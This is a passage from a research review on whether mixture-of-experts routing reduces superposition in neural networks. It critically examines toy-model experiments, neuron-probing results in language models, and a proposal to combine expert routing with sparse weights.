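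The paper describes pₑ in two ways that give different results when k is greater than 1. If pₑ is the probability that the router selects expert e, the values sum to k, and dividing by k gives a proper average. If pₑ is the expert's average weight in the output, the values sum to 1, and dividing by k makes the result k times too small. For 20 one-dimensional experts with two features each and k = 5, the first definition gives 2 features per dimension and the second gives 0.4. The ambiguity doesn't affect the comparison between the dense model and the one with four experts, where k = 1, but it could exaggerate the trend as the number of experts grows.

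The dense model also had the lowest reconstruction loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed with more experts. According to the paper's abstract, such networks may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". In these results, the performance claim holds only approximately, and only for the models with the most experts. Some of the extra loss may come from using fewer dimensions, since the dense model uses four or five times as many on each input. When Chaudhari and colleagues kept the number of active dimensions the same in much smaller models with two or three features, adding experts lowered the average loss.

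Less superposition can also mean that a model represents fewer features. In another comparison, with 20 features and six dimensions, the dense model represented ten features and a model with three experts represented eight. The measure is based on weight size. The definition of Shi and colleagues would also require checking how accurately a decoder recovers each feature.

Much overlap remains inside the experts. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models, each with ten experts of ten dimensions, on 100 features. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had no feature that was free of overlap, 387 had one, and 152 had more than one. The experts had 10,000 dimensions in total, but only 706 features were free of overlap. Starting each router with ten features assigned to each expert raised that number only to 1,014.

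In theory, routing could remove all overlap. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a network with a separate expert for every possible set of active features. If five of 100 features are active at a time, it needs about 75 million experts. Its router also has to identify which features are active, and that is most of the original problem.

### Experts in language models

Trained language models show a similar difference between experts and dense layers. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 models, some dense and some with experts, in *The Expert Strikes Back*. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a kind of code, they trained a classifier that could use only a few neurons. A single neuron was often almost enough to detect the concept in the models with experts, but single neurons did much worse in the dense models, where the classifier needed more of them. The advantage was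 greatest in models that use the smallest share of their experts for each token.

Model size alone doesn't seem to explain the result. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, had clearer neurons than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion.

But the router may explain part of this result. Herbst and colleagues began with 5,000 tokens for each concept, half with the concept and half without. For each expert, they kept only the tokens that the router sent to it. If the router sends an expert 90% of the tokens with the concept and 5% of the others, 2,250 positive examples and 125 negative ones remain. Unless the researchers balance the classes again, a classifier that always predicts the concept is present gets an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 on the original balanced tokens.

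Herbst and colleagues also report the result for the best expert in the best layer, which favours experts whose tokens the router has already sorted. A model that sends each token to a smaller share of its experts can sort tokens more finely, which could also produce part of the trend. They acknowledge that the router acts as a first, coarse filter. An expert's neuron may indicate a concept perfectly on the tokens it receives because the router has already done much of the detection.

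Shi and colleagues rank evidence about features by how strong a claim it supports. A successful classifier ranks near the bottom, because it shows only that the information is present. Showing that the network uses the feature requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

Herbst and colleagues partly do this for whole experts. They used a language model to describe what each expert does. One expert, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. For each of 30 experts, they then wrote prompts on which that expert should help to predict a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to that word. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. However, the contributions were calculated, not measured by removing an expert or changing a neuron inside it.

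The researchers don't claim that experts are entirely free of superposition, and they say features may also be in superposition between experts. This could happen when several experts run at once and their outputs are added. With 64 experts and eight active at a time, there are about 4.4 billion combinations. A combination could therefore represent a feature that no single expert represents, even if each expert has a simple description.

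### Combining routing with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues propose combining expert routing with weight sparsity. In their experiments, sparse weights let them keep more activations nonzero before units became polysemantic. They reason that routing might similarly let a model have more nonzero weights without computing in superposition, because it wouldn't use all of them on every input. This would help with their largest practical problem, which is keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For example, a model with 16 experts per layer and one active at a time could have 160 million nonzero expert weights but use only 10 million on each token.

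The experts would still share the residual stream. The toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues can't show what happens there, because their inputs have one feature per coordinate and each expert has its own hidden dimensions. In a transformer, four experts might each write five different features to the same five channels. Each expert on its own would be free of superposition, but each channel could carry any of four features, depending on which expert had written to it.

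This would be context-dependent reuse, with the router's choice as the flag. Routing would even require fewer connections, because a neuron inside an expert runs only in the right context and doesn't need a connection to a flag. Reuse would be harder for components outside the experts, because attention heads run on every token and the stream contains only what an expert wrote, not which expert wrote it. These components would have to compute the context from whatever the router had read.

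The router reads the same stream, so if features overlap there, interference may also make it select the wrong expert. A whole subnetwork designed for another context could then process the input, as happens when the wrong supermask is chosen.

Whether such a model would be easier to read depends largely on the router. If a channel has 20 connections to each of 16 experts, it has 320 connections in that layer, far more than the 47 per channel that made the bracket circuit hard to trace. But a reader who knows which expert is active has to consider only 20. If the router's choices follow a simple rule, routing divides one difficult problem into 16 smaller ones. Otherwise, the reader also has to explain the router.

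No published model seems to combine expert routing with weight sparsity. Such a model would make reuse easier to test, because the router's choices would provide a list of contexts. Researchers could check whether a residual channel carries different features on tokens that go to different experts. They could then send a token to another expert and see whether that expert treats the same channel value as a different feature. Routing would have reduced the overlap if the channels kept their meanings whichever expert was active, but would have moved it into the residual stream if their meanings changed.
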